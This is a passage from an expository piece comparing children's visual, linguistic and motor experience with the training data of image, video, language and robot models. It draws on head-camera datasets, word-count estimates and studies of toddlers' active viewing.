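The order of the entries in the middle of this table depends on how the bytes are counted. Storing the same photographs at 512 by 512 pixels would quadruple the bytes without adding any new objects. The comparison also favors the image sets, because their pixels are uncompressed while the retina has already compressed the child's signal, by at least a factor of ten on Zheng and Meister's figures. If the photographs were also compressed tenfold, DINOv3's set would shrink to 3.3 × 10^13 bytes and the child would be ahead by more than three to one. Counting at the cone cells instead would put the child ahead of DINOv3's uncompressed images by about 70 to one. With either adjustment,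 ImageNet would still be behind the child, and the child would still not be clearly ahead of WebLI-100B.

The comparison with video depends less on these choices. At ten frames a second, uncompressed video of this size takes two megabytes a second, the same as LeCun's rate for a pair of eyes. At that frame rate, V-JEPA 2's collection is 62 times as large as the child's input, whether measured in bytes or in hours. LeCun points out that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube in 30 minutes. His calculation is a decent argument for training machines on video, but it gives no reason to think that children receive more data than video-trained machines do.

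### Are the bytes worth anything?

An obvious objection to counting bytes is that repeated bytes add little information. A toddler who stares at a cup for a minute receives 120 megabytes by LeCun's count, and nearly all of it repeats the first second. The measurements from Koch and colleagues don't remove this repetition, because they analysed the firing in stretches of up to 40 milliseconds. This takes out predictable patterns within a stretch but leaves repetition over longer periods.

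Text is repetitive too, as Betker replied to the same objection, because people write about the same few subjects day after day. Zheng and Meister cite a classic estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, because readers can so often guess the next letter. A character normally takes up eight bits in a file, so LeCun's 0.9 × 10^14 bytes of text hold about 1.1 × 10^13 bytes of information. The child's visual stream would hold less information than the text if it were just over ten times as large as its real content, which is very likely given how slowly most scenes change.

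LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text, but in the post that Le copied he calls redundancy "precisely what you need for Self-Supervised Learning to work well". This is plausible, because a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of a clip can only succeed if the visible parts give some clue to the hidden ones. It would have nothing to learn from pure static, where every pixel is independent of the others. When a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out the other side, the later frames are partly predictable from the earlier ones, and a model that gets good at predicting them has learned something about how objects move.

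But even if redundancy in the data is useful, it doesn't follow that every redundant byte counts. A frozen picture is perfectly redundant, and a learner gets nothing from it after the first look. Learners benefit from structure they haven't yet worked out, and a second hour of watching the same cup contains much less of that than the first.

Some of the remaining bytes are useless because no learner could predict them, and LeCun favours training methods, such as V-JEPA 2's, that ignore them. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he adds that self-supervised learning turned out to be "much harder" from video than from text. By his account, then, a good learner discards much of the stream, and 10^14 bytes is an upper limit on the visual data a four-year-old could have learned from.

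On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman raised a related objection with LeCun, that language is already compressed, so a byte of it may hold more than a byte of video. LeCun answered that the physical world is much richer than anything language can express, and that most of what people know comes from interacting with that world. He may be right about what text leaves out, but his answer doesn't establish how many bytes of video are worth one byte of text.

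### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather around a billion, which seems to make counting the bytes through the optic nerve pointless. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which at one bit per character is 10 bits a second. A record holder at solving a Rubik's cube blindfoldedTook 5.5 seconds to study the cube's arrangement (about 65 bits) before starting, or about 12 bits a second. Other tasks range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects.

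At 10 bits a second, a four-year-old's waking life comes to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's total.

However, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, this rate measures how much uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of a task. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed doesn't. An image recogniser looks similarly slow by this measure, because choosing one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories conveys at most 10 bits per photograph. Its training data amounts to far more than 10 bits for each of the 1.28 million photographs, because the pixels also shaped the network's weights.

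Zheng and Meister try to extend the limit from behaviour to learning. In an earlier draft, they calculated that a person absorbing 10 bits a second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. They considered the objection that the brain also learns unconsciously from the millions of images that cross the retina, and answered it with a well-known experiment in which raising kittens among vertical stripes changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw lines across a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning that restriction takes only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other general statistics of natural scenes also take few bits to learn, because they are much the same in every part of the visual field and the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each part.

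The kitten example shows that tuning the early stages of vision may need very little information, but it is much weaker evidence about learning what a cup, a dog or a particular aunt looks like from every side. Convolutional networks have a similar saving built into their design, but they still do better with a million photographs than with a thousand. The earlier draft also acknowledges that nobody can directly test whether the brain takes in information faster than behaviour can reveal it. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

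The amount of data a child learns from lies somewhere between 72 megabytes and 10^14 bytes. The upper figure is more than a million times the lower, so the amount remains very uncertain.

### Counting words instead

Children receive more data than language models by LeCun's count of what they see, but far less if we count only the words they hear. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on how much the people around them talk, or 6 million to 60 million words by age five. The 30 trillion tokens on LeCun's slides are about 20 trillion words, about 330,000 times as many as a child at the top of that range has heard. At LeCun's three bytes a token, 60 million words come to about 270 megabytes, which by his count is a little over two minutes of vision.

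Frank suggests several reasons why children might manage with so few words. They may be born with some knowledge of objects and people, and adults often simplify their speech and respond to what the child does. Children also hear words while seeing and touching the things they refer to. If that matters, the bytes through the optic nerve help explain how a child learns language from so little speech. Frank also warns that some of the gap may come from the tests, since researchers usually give language models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help.

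## What head-camera recordings show about variety and naming

Hours and bytes measure how much visual data reaches a child's eyes, but not how varied it is. A child who spent a year in one kitchen would receive plenty of data but see only what that kitchen contained. To find out what children have in view, researchers attach small cameras to their heads. The cameras record egocentric video, which is video from the wearer's viewpoint, and the soundtrack includes what people say to the child.

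### How much of a childhood the recordings cover

For *From faces to hands*, Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith (2016) collected 143 hours of video from 34 infants aged one month to two years. They analysed one frame every five seconds, about 103,000 in all. With roughly four hours per infant, the recordings are better for comparing ages than for describing any one child's life.

SAYCam follows three children from about 6 to 32 months. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), their parents recorded about two hours a week, and the researchers encouraged them to film one hour at a fixed time and the other at a random time. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) count 221, 141 and 137 hours from the three children, or 499 hours in total. Other papers give slightly lower totals, such as 478 hours in *BabyVLM-V2* (2025).

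SAYCam's videos have fairly low resolution, and the camera's narrow vertical view often cuts off the child's hands. In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) tried to fix both problems by mounting an action camera upright on a child's safety helmet. The camera covers 100 degrees vertically and 75 horizontally, so an adult's face and a toy in the child's hands fit in the same picture. The 2025 release has 868 hours from 31 families, and the 2026 release, which Frank and colleagues used, has 2,701 hours from 51 children. BabyView's *Dataset* page gives a target of 4,000 hours, or about one year of a child's waking life.

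These collections mostly cover the first three years of life. *ChildLens* (Suffo, Martin and colleagues) adds 109 hours of recordings from 62 children aged three to five, who wore the camera in a vest.

| Collection | Hours | Children | Average per child | Total as waking time, at 4,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fausey and colleagues | 143 | 34 | 4 hours | 13 days |
| SAYCam | 499 | 3 | 166 hours | 1.5 months |
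| BabyView, 2025 release | 868 | 31 | 28 hours | 2.6 months |
| BabyView, 2026 release | 2,701 | 51 | 53 hours | 8 months |
| ChildLens | 109 | 62 | 1.8 hours | 10 days |

The last column combines data from different children, so it overstates how much is known about any one childhood. The SAYCam child with the most video has 221 hours, which is under 3% of the roughly 8,000 hours a child is awake over two years and about 1% of a five-year-old's total waking hours. In the mostly English part of BabyView, individual children contribute between 0.2 and 192 hours. Pooling also exaggerates the variety one child sees, because BabyView includes dozens of kitchens and a single child mostly sees one.

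*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) covers far more of each childhood. It recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days, gathering about 1.18 million hours. That total implies roughly six simultaneous recordings per home, so the devices were presumably in the rooms and not on the child.

Parents also choose when to record. BabyView families can withdraw any part of a recording for six months afterwards, the recordings include no bathtime, and most of the video comes from inside the home. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports that speech covers 78% of BabyView's running time, compared with 19% in Ego4D, a large collection of video from cameras worn by adults. Living with a toddler must explain some of that difference, but it also fits Frank and colleagues' suspicion that parents tend to record during talkative parts of the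 day.

The families are unusual too. All three SAYCam children are first-borns of academic parents. In BabyView's 2025 release, 24 of the 31 families include a parent with a graduate degree, and all but two live in the United States. The recordings probably contain more speech and fewer places than an ordinary day. Frank and colleagues think children's real surroundings are "almost certainly more variable" than those in BabyView.

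### What fills the view

Young babies see a lot of faces. Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, analysed over 72,000 head-camera images from 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months. Faces were in view for 15 minutes of every waking hour for the youngest infants and 5 minutes for the oldest. The faces were mostly close up, with both eyes visible, and belonged to few people. According to *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (Smith and Slone, 2017), the three most frequent people account for about 80% of the faces an infant sees in the first year. At the youngest infants' rate, a baby awake for ten hours a day would see faces for two and a half hours, including about two hours of the same three people.

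As children get older, the recordings show fewer faces and more hands. Fausey and colleagues found that most of the hands in view were touching objects at every age they studied.

Part of this pattern may depend on where the camera points. Nikolov and D'Souza (2026), in *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime*, recorded 29 children aged 2 to 30 months at play, using a camera with a taller field of view than most earlier ones. Changes with age in how often faces appeared differed between the top, middle and bottom of the picture, and the middle compares most directly with the older studies.

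Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues (2018), in *The developing infant creates a curriculum for statistical learning*, describe the child's input as a series of narrow datasets, each different from the last. They suggest that this order may act as a curriculum. Networks usually receive their training photographs in random order. The order of children's input is well documented, but it is still unknown whether they would learn less from a different one.

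Like faces, objects are unevenly distributed in what infants see. In *Real-world visual statistics and infants' first-learned object names*, Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2017) labelled the objects in 8.5 hours of mealtime video from eight infants of around nine months. The scenes were cluttered, but a small number of kinds of object made up nearly a third of the objects labelled, and most kinds were rare.

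Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects*, found the same pattern across all 868 hours of BabyView's 2025 release. They took one frame a second, about 3.16 million frames, and used object-detection software to look for things named by 288 nouns on a standard checklist of early vocabulary. Chairs and toys appeared constantly, while penguins and vitamins hardly ever did. Two of the researchers checked the software by labelling 100 frames by hand. About 71% of its detections were right, and it found 81% of the objects. These errors are unlikely to explain why chairs dominate, but they make the counts for rare objects unreliable, since a few false detections could easily outnumber the correct ones.

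Children's views of objects in the same category vary a great deal. *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view* (Yang, Sepuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that children see objects at odd angles, partly hidden and surrounded by clutter. Many categories, especially animals, appear mostly as depictions, so a child who recognises a giraffe at the zoo may have learned what one looks like almost entirely from books and toys.

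### Many frames, few different objects

ImageNet has about 1,280 photographs per category. Orhan and colleagues put together about 58,000 labelled frames from one SAYCam child, in only 26 categories. That is around 2,200 frames per category, more than ImageNet has, but they all come from one toddler's surroundings. Similarly, in the BabyView counts, a single cup that stays in view for ten minutes adds 600 detections.

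Toybox, a collection of videos of toys and household objects, also has many frames but few distinct objects. It contains about 2.3 million frames of 12 kinds of object, or about 190,000 frames per kind, but only 30 objects of each kind.

The published analyses of BabyView count detections rather than distinct objects, so we can only guess how many different chairs a child sees. If a home has a dozen chairs, a child would need to visit more than a hundred such homes to see 1,280 different chairs. Nurseries, cafés and picture books would supply some of the remaining chairs, but probably not most of them.

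It isn't clear how much this repetition matters. Children get more varied views of each object than adults do. *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views* (2021) compares images of the same toys from children and their parents, and the toys looked larger and more varied in the children's images. Long and colleagues suggest that repetition could even help. The same objects and words come up at every meal, and this familiar setting might make it easier to learn about something rare, such as a pomegranate.

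In experiments by Frank and colleagues, networks learned words about as well from a few children's video as from the same amount of video from many children. But those networks used a vision model already trained on 1.7 billion web photographs, so their training included plenty of variety even before the children's video.

### Counting named examples

A child gets the equivalent of an ImageNet label when someone says "cup" while a cup is in view. Researchers call it referential alignment when an utterance refers to something the child can see at that moment.

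Frank and colleagues counted 697 utterances an hour in BabyView. They had a commercial AI model rate each one against the video frame at its midpoint, and the model rated 10% as aligned. Human raters agreed with most of those ratings but also found some aligned pairs that the model had missed. Because the model had rated 90% of all pairs as unaligned, even a small miss rate among them adds many aligned pairs, and the corrected figure is about 16%.

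Frank and colleagues don't extend this to a whole childhood, but the sum is easy to do with their assumption of 4,000 waking hours a year:

697 × 4,000 × 10% ≈ 280,000 named examples a year

697 × 4,000 × 16% ≈ 450,000 named examples a year

At these rates, a child would reach ImageNet's total of 1.28 million labels at around age four, with estimates ranging from 2.9 to 4.6 years. This is surprising if one thinks children learn almost without labels.

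The figure of 697 utterances an hour is also an upper estimate. It includes the child's own speech, and Frank and colleagues expect the rate to be too high for an ordinary day. Frank's earlier estimate, that children hear 100,000 to a million words a month, supports this. Utterances in BabyView average five words, by Lin and colleagues' count, so 697 an hour would come to nearly 1.2 million words a month.

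The 10% also includes utterances that don't name the visible thing. Only 7% of the utterances named it, and most of the other aligned ones were phrases like "look at that!", which direct the child's attention but don't supply a label.

| Assumptions | Named examples a year | Time to reach 1.28 million |
|---|---|---|
| 697 utterances an hour, 16% aligned | 446,000 | 2.9 years |
| 697 utterances an hour, 10% aligned | 279,000 | 4.6 years |
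| 697 utterances an hour, 7% with a spoken name | 195,000 | 6.6 years |
| 1 million words a month, 10% aligned | 240,000 | 5.3 years |
| 100,000 words a month, 10% aligned | 24,000 | 53 years |

The claim "comparable to ImageNet by about four or five" seems fair for a talkative family. But a child who hears 100,000 words a month would have received about 120,000 named examples by the fifth birthday, less than a tenth of ImageNet's labels.

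These totals also include repeats for the child but not for ImageNet. A child hears "cup" over and over about the same cup, whereas each ImageNet label belongs to a different photograph. If repeats are counted for both, an ImageNet network receives 115 million presentations, 50 to 80 times what even the generous estimate gives a five-year-old.

People also don't mainly name the things children see most. Clerkin, Yu and Smith (2017), in *Learning Object Names from Visual Pervasiveness*, found that people seldom named the objects most often in view at mealtimes, although English-speaking children tend to learn those names first. In BabyView, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a weak correlation (0.185) between how often an object is visible and how often people say its name.

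The range of categories is also narrow, at least in any one setting. *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning* (Clerkin and Smith, 2022) covers 87 mealtimes from 14 infants, about 16 hours. Of the categories whose names children usually understand before 18 months, 89 were both in view and named at least once, though not necessarily at the same meal. ImageNet, by comparison, has 1,000 categories.

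### How closely the words match the view

*Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a different method to measure alignment in 325 hours of speech from 19 BabyView children. The researchers used CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, to score each utterance against the frames that occurred during it, and kept the highest score. They also asked 80 people to match frames with utterances, choosing among four options each time.

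People did better on pairs that CLIP scored highly, and they were right about half the time at a score of 0.25. Tan and colleagues counted an utterance as highly aligned if it scored at least 0.24, a cut-off from earlier work, and 12.64% of utterances did. That figure is between Frank and colleagues' two figures. The agreement gives some support to the methods, but both studies use BabyView, so they share its biases.

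The cut-off is fairly lenient, because an adult who hears an utterance scoring near it has only even odds of picking the right picture out of four. CLIP also gave some high scores for the wrong reason, as when someone in a kitchen offered to fetch a fork and there was no fork in view. But it processed only the centre of each picture, so it could miss a book at the bottom edge. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower. Much of the remaining speech was not about the scene, such as adults talking to each other or promising the child a trip to the park.

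Lin and colleagues compared BabyView with the training data that developers normally use. They scored how well the words matched the pictures in real pairs, then shuffled the pairs and scored them again. Their measure runs from 0, where the real pairs score no better than the shuffled ones, to 1, where the two sets of scores don't overlap.

| Source of the pairs | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 |
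| Ego4D (adults' wearable cameras) | 0.017 |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 |

If a tenth of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest were random, this measure would give only about 0.05, so a score of 0.012 doesn't mean that only 1.2% of utterances match. BabyView scored 0.059 with a second scoring network, so the low scores are compatible with the 10 to 16% from the other studies. Adults' recordings score about as low as children's, which suggests that loosely matched speech is normal in everyday life, not just around toddlers.

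A child thus gets many frames showing relatively few different objects. In a talkative home, the child may also get as many labels as ImageNet has, but they are far less reliable. The labels may be somewhat more reliable for the child than they seem on video, because a head camera records what is in front of the child but not where the child is looking. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* describes an eye-tracking study in which infants playing with toys tended to settle on one thing in view, instead of looking around at many, when they heard an object's name. If they settle on the right one, they have worked out which object the name refers to, which a network given the whole frame still has to do.

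Families differ in how well their speech matches what the child sees. Tan and colleagues found that some averaged around 16% high alignment and others closer to 8%. Combined with the tenfold range in how much speech children hear, this twofold difference could give one child 20 times as many named examples as another (384,000 a year against 19,000). All the families in that study live in the United States and speak only English at home. Tan and colleagues suspect that alignment differs elsewhere, partly because caregivers in different cultures draw infants' attention to objects differently.

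They conclude that however children learn words, the method must work despite large differences in alignment. The same reasoning applies to the number of labels. Children in quiet families also learn what cups and dogs are, so a million labels can't be necessary for that, even if some children hear that many.

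## How much children act, and whether choosing their own views helps

A child who seldom hears the word "cup" can still pick one up, turn it over and drop it. Each action, together with what the child then perceives, is an interactive sample. Counts of images or named examples leave out this part of a child's experience.

### Why an action can teach more than a view

Suppose a child wants to find out how far a cup can stick out over the edge of a table before it falls. If she always tries the middle of the range still in doubt, each try halves that range, and ten tries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. If she instead watches other people put cups down at random, she needs to see about 2,000 cups to reach the same precision, because most are placed where she already knows whether they will fall. In general, narrowing the range to a fraction ε of its original width takes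 about log2(1/ε) chosen tries or 2/ε random observations.

This is close to the most that choosing can help a learner. Toddlers don't search this methodically, and a learner can't pick the best next question without knowing which ones are still open.

Acting also helps children tell causes apart. If a light comes on whenever a parent walks into the room, a child who only watches can't tell whether the parent or the switch turns it on, but a child who can reach the switch can find out by pressing it. Even very young babies learn from the effects of what they do. Adolph and Hospodar, in *Motor Development*, describe experiments in which infants kicked one leg, both together or each in turn, depending on which pattern made a mobile above them jiggle. Newborns changed the way they sucked to hear a sound or see a scene they preferred.

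### Steps and falls

*How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph, Cole and colleagues, 2012) found that infants aged 12 to 19 months, filmed while playing freely, averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that the study covered 151 infants in a playroom with a caregiver, and that they were moving only 32% of the time. That works out at about two steps a second while they were moving.

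The average covers only play, and infants spend much of the day in a high chair or a car seat. Franchak, Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Infants’ Daily Routines Shape Opportunities for Perceptual-Motor Exploration*, sent text messages to the caregivers of 120 infants at random moments and asked what the child was doing. Play took up 48% of waking time. Infants were strapped in or held for 84% of the time they spent eating and 97% of the time on errands, so they can have walked little during either. If all the steps happen in play, a year of walking comes to:

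4,000 waking hours × 48% × 2,368 steps an hour ≈ 4.5 million steps

The same calculation gives about 33,000 falls. It assumes that play at home is as active as play in a laboratory with stairs and a small slide, and that toddlers play as much as the infants in the survey, who were all under 14 months.

Other counts give lower or higher totals. Franchak, Kretch and colleagues (2011), in *Head-Mounted Eye Tracking*, cite an earlier count, also led by Adolph, of 1,200 steps an hour, which would halve the yearly total. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* gives about 9,000 steps a day for toddlers learning to walk, or 3.3 million a year. A researcher interviewed by Popular Science said that toddlers took about 4,000 steps an hour when the caregiver wasn't playing with them, which would raise the yearly total to 7.7 million. These figures support only a rough estimate of a few million steps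 a year.

### Hands and eyes

Infants spend even more of the day handling objects than walking. SRCD's *Let Babies Play!* (2021) summarises a study in which Herzberg and colleagues filmed 40 infants aged 13, 18 or 23 months on two home visits each. The infants spent 60% of their time interacting with objects, moving between dozens of them an hour, and they spent as long on boxes, remote controls and cabinet doors as on toys. The researchers counted only cases where a hand moved an object, which excluded banging on a table. At that rate, a toddler awake for 4,000 hours a year would handle objects for 2,400 of them.

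That figure may be too high for a whole day, because experimenters visit to film when the child is up and about. In the text-message survey, infants of 10 to 13 months were holding something for 44.5% of playtime, 51.1% of mealtimes and about 28% of time on errands. Weighted by how much of the waking day each activity takes up, these rates average 44%, or about 1,750 hours a year. The two figures are compatible, because the surveyed infants were younger than most of those in the filmed study and "holding" excludes actions such as pushing a door.

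It is harder to say how many separate samples those hours contain. *A Longitudinal Study of Preterm Infants at 12 and 30 Months* counted 4.15 bouts of object handling a minute among 20 one-year-olds born early, in recordings of five to seven minutes with a parent. If children handled objects at that rate during all their playtime, a year would contain about 480,000 bouts. A child may turn, shake and bite an object within a single bout, and each of those actions could also count as a sample.

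Eye movements are children's most frequent actions and among the first that babies control. By comparison, infants don't begin reaching for stationary objects until they are four to six months old, according to *Infants in Control*. Adolph and Hospodar call vision "essentially a motor behavior", since seeing something clearly means pointing the eyes at it. The 2011 paper by Franchak and colleagues gives an estimate of 50,000 eye movements a day for infants, which is 18 million a year, or 9 million in the first six months. Over 11.5 waking hours, the daily figure works out to about 1.2 a second, somewhat below the fixation rates that researchers have measured with babies in front of screens.

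| Action | Rate | Total for a year | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,368 an hour of play | 4.5 million | Adolph and colleagues |
| Falls | 17 an hour of play | 33,000 | Adolph and colleagues |
| Handling objects | 60% of time at home | 2,400 hours | SRCD |
| Holding objects | 44% of play, meals and errands | 1,750 hours | Franchak and colleagues, 2026 |
| Eye movements | 50,000 a day | 18 million | Franchak and colleagues, 2011 |

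None of these rates holds from birth to age five. Very young babies can do little to change their view. *Infants’ use of eye movements to explore their natural environment* found that the youngest infants recorded, who also had little control of their heads, moved their eyes over the narrowest range, and concluded that they probably sample their surroundings less actively. Franchak, Rousey and Wang (2026), in *Natural Statistics of Infants’ Everyday Motor Experiences*, used sensors sewn into leggings to track infants' body position at home for up to ten hours. Infants aged four to seven months sometimes stayed in one position for over an hour, while among those aged 11 to 14 months, a larger share of the spells in one position lasted less than a minute.

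Upbringing matters as well. Casillas and Elliott, in *Cross-cultural differences in children’s object handling at home*, found that children handled objects differently in a Mayan and a Papuan community, and thought the way adults carry infants was part of the reason. Adolph and Hospodar report that infants in Tajikistan, who spend much of the day and night bound in a cradle, walk weeks to months later than infants elsewhere. They still learn to walk, so the American totals can't be a minimum requirement.

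### Machines that act

The closest machine equivalent is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score. It performed 50 million actions in each game, or about 38 days of continuous play. At a toddler's rate, 50 million walking steps would take about 11 years, and the same number of eye movements would take under three years.

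The program's 38 days of play equal about 12 weeks of a small child's waking life, so a five-year-old has had over 20 times as long to act. But the program spent all 38 days on a single game.

Later programs needed far less play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a program that beat the human reference score on the median game after 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play. The human testers in the 2015 study had also practised each game for about two hours, but they already had decades of experience of moving objects, which the program lacked. At the other extreme, OpenAI's program for the strategy game Dota 2 had played against itself for about 45,000 years by 2019. Simulation lets developers give a program more experience than any human could gain in a lifetime.

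Physical experience is harder to collect, and until recently young children had far more of it than robot training sets contained. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its 2025 model π0.5 on about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks, along with other data. A toddler gets that much physical experience in two or three months. But in November 2025 another company, Generalist AI, announced GEN-0, a model trained on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation. A toddler would need more than a century to spend that long handling objects.

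Those hours are mostly demonstrations, in which a person chooses the actions and the model is trained to copy them. Unlike ordinary video, the recordings include the actions, but the model couldn't choose actions to test its own predictions. So a toddler may still have had more self-chosen physical experience than a robot model trained on a hundred times as many hours.

### Toddlers' views as training data

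Children's many actions are useful only if they produce good input. One way to test whether they do is to train one network on recordings of what children see as a result of their own choices, train another on someone else's view of the same events, and compare the two.

In 2018, Bambach and colleagues recorded 26 pairs of toddlers and parents playing with 24 toys for an average of seven and a half minutes. Toddler and parent each wore a head camera and an eye tracker. The researchers kept the frames in which the wearer was looking at a toy, which gave 258,250 from the toddlers and 217,290 from the parents. They blurred each frame away from the point of gaze, as the eye does, and cropped it to one of five sizes. Then they trained networks to name the toys and tested them on 3,072 clean photographs of the same toys against a black background.

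Networks trained on the toddlers' frames did better at every crop size. The toys looked bigger to the toddlers, who have short arms and hold things close to their faces. To test whether size mattered, Bambach and colleagues split a sample of the toddlers' frames into two sets of 5,000, and the network trained on the set with larger toys did better. Training on dissimilar views of each toy also worked better than training on similar ones, but an ordinary sample of the toddlers' views, with many near-repeats and a few odd angles, worked better than either.

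The toddlers' set was 19% larger than the parents', which might explain some of the main result. Bambach, Crandall and colleagues largely rule this out as the whole explanation with a smaller experiment in *An Egocentric Perspective on Active Vision and Visual Object Learning in Toddlers*. They used 957 whole frames from toddlers and 957 from parents, without eye tracking, and labelled the largest toys in each. The toddlers' frames supplied slightly fewer labels, but the best networks reached 36% accuracy with them and 13% with the parents' frames. Guessing would give about 4%.

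It is less clear how far the advantage extends beyond this test. The test photographs were close-ups, which resemble a toddler's view of a toy more than a parent's. A test with small toys across a room might have favoured the parents' views. All the networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet.

### Following a toddler's gaze

In *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2026) removed the pretraining and most of the labels. They used recordings of 38 toddlers (average age 18 months) and their caregivers, again playing with 24 toys. The paper gives the average session length as 15 minutes in its methods and 12 in its discussion. The researchers cropped each frame to a square 14 degrees wide around the point of gaze, roughly what a person sees in the middle of the visual field.

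An untrained network then learned to give similar internal descriptions to squares that were close together in time. The idea is that a toy's identity changes more slowly than its appearance. If a child turns a toy car for two seconds, the network learns to treat its front and side as the same thing. The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on top of it to name the toys, using labels. They trained on 30 of the pairs and tested on the other eight.

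To find out how much gaze mattered, the researchers also trained networks on squares cropped from the centre of the toddlers' camera view and from random places in it.

| Where the squares came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Toddlers' gaze | 86.3% |
| Adults' gaze | 85.1% |
| Centre of the toddlers' camera view | 83.8% |
| Random places in the toddlers' camera view | 73.6% |

Results were almost 13 percentage points better with the places toddlers looked at than with random places, but only 2.5 points better than with the centre of the view. Tracking the eyes added little because toddlers usually turn their heads towards what they want to look at, so the centre of the camera view already reflects a choice.

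Yu and colleagues also report an improvement of about 8 points over a method that takes a much larger square from the centre of the view, as studies without eye trackers tend to do. Most of the improvement comes from using a smaller square. The larger central square gave 78.4%, and shrinking it to 14 degrees added 5.4 points without using gaze data. The smaller square leaves out clutter, but also the blurry surroundings that a real child sees.

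The difference between toddlers and adults in the table is only 1.2 points, which is within the variation between training runs. A separate comparison gives better evidence. For the 28 toddlers with usable fixation data, Yu and colleagues trained a separate network on each person's recording, and the toddlers' recordings gave significantly better results than the adults'. The toddlers looked for longer at objects they were holding. This fits the finding that networks learned best from the toddlers' recordings when they linked views up to 1.5 seconds apart, whereas lengthening the interval only made learning from the adults' recordings worse. By then, an adult is often looking at a different toy. But these adults were caregivers watching a child, and they might look at objects quite differently if they were alone.

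A network trained on one toddler's recording did almost as well as one trained on all the toddlers' recordings together. Yu and colleagues conclude that a few minutes of a toddler's central vision are enough to learn strong object representations. This is impressive data efficiency, but the task was to tell apart 24 toys that also appeared in the training video. It did not test whether the network could recognise new examples of a category, as a two-year-old can recognise a cup of a kind they have never seen. The classifier also needed labelled examples of every toy.

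### Choosing and merely receiving

All these networks were passive. The toddler decided where to look and what to pick up, and the network received the resulting pictures afterwards, as it would any others. The experiments show that toddlers' choices produce good training data, but they don't measure what a learner gains from making the choices itself.

The gain from choosing views could be larger than the experiments suggest, because a good choice depends on what the learner already knows. A toddler turns a toy to see the side that is still unfamiliar, but every side is unfamiliar to an untrained network, which might have learned more from other views. Yu and colleagues note that their toddlers had at least a year of visual experience before the recordings began, and that a fuller model would have to produce its own gaze shifts. The gain could also be smaller, because if all the benefit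 comes from large, steady, varied views, a well-edited video would work just as well as handling the toy.

Giving an active learner and a passive one the same views separates the effect of acting from the effect of the views themselves. Harman, Humphrey and Goodale (1999) did this with adults in *Active manual control of object views facilitates visual recognition*. Some people rotated unfamiliar three-dimensional objects on a computer screen, and others watched a replay of the same rotations. The people who had controlled the rotation later recognised the objects more efficiently. Acting therefore seems to help beyond the views it produces, at least in adults. But adults already know how to recognise objects, and they may simply have paid more attention when they were in control.

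*Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (Held and Hein, 1963) reports the best-known experiment on young animals. Kittens lived in the dark except for some hours a day in a kind of carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements carried a second kitten around in a basket. Both saw much the same striped walls. The kittens that had walked learned to put out their paws when approaching a surface and to avoid an apparent drop. The kittens that had been carried did not, though they caught up within days once they could move freely in the light.

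Held and Hein's result is strong evidence that a young animal has to act to learn to guide its movements by sight. It is much weaker evidence about recognition, since the kittens never had to tell one object from another. The passive kittens may also have learned that what they saw was unrelated to how their legs moved, which would be a worse start than having learned nothing. Nobody has yet estimated how many watched samples equal one self-chosen sample for a toddler learning what a cup looks like.

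## Tests of children against image recognisers

Comparing the data efficiency of children and networks requires measuring what children can recognise as well as how much they have seen. Clear photographs of common objects are too easy for this, since adults and networks both get nearly all of them right. Researchers therefore make the test harder by adding noise, breaking up outlines or showing each picture for a fraction of a second, and they give the same pictures to children and machines.

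### Noisy and warped photographs

Huber and colleagues tested 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, from 17 schools in Bern, and nine adults. Together they completed 23,474 trials. In each trial, a photograph appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise that cut short further processing of the image. The participant then chose among 16 categories, such as knife, oven, bird and dog, by pointing at an icon on a printed sheet. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. To keep four-year-olds interested, the experimenters made the task a game in which the child was a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide in training.

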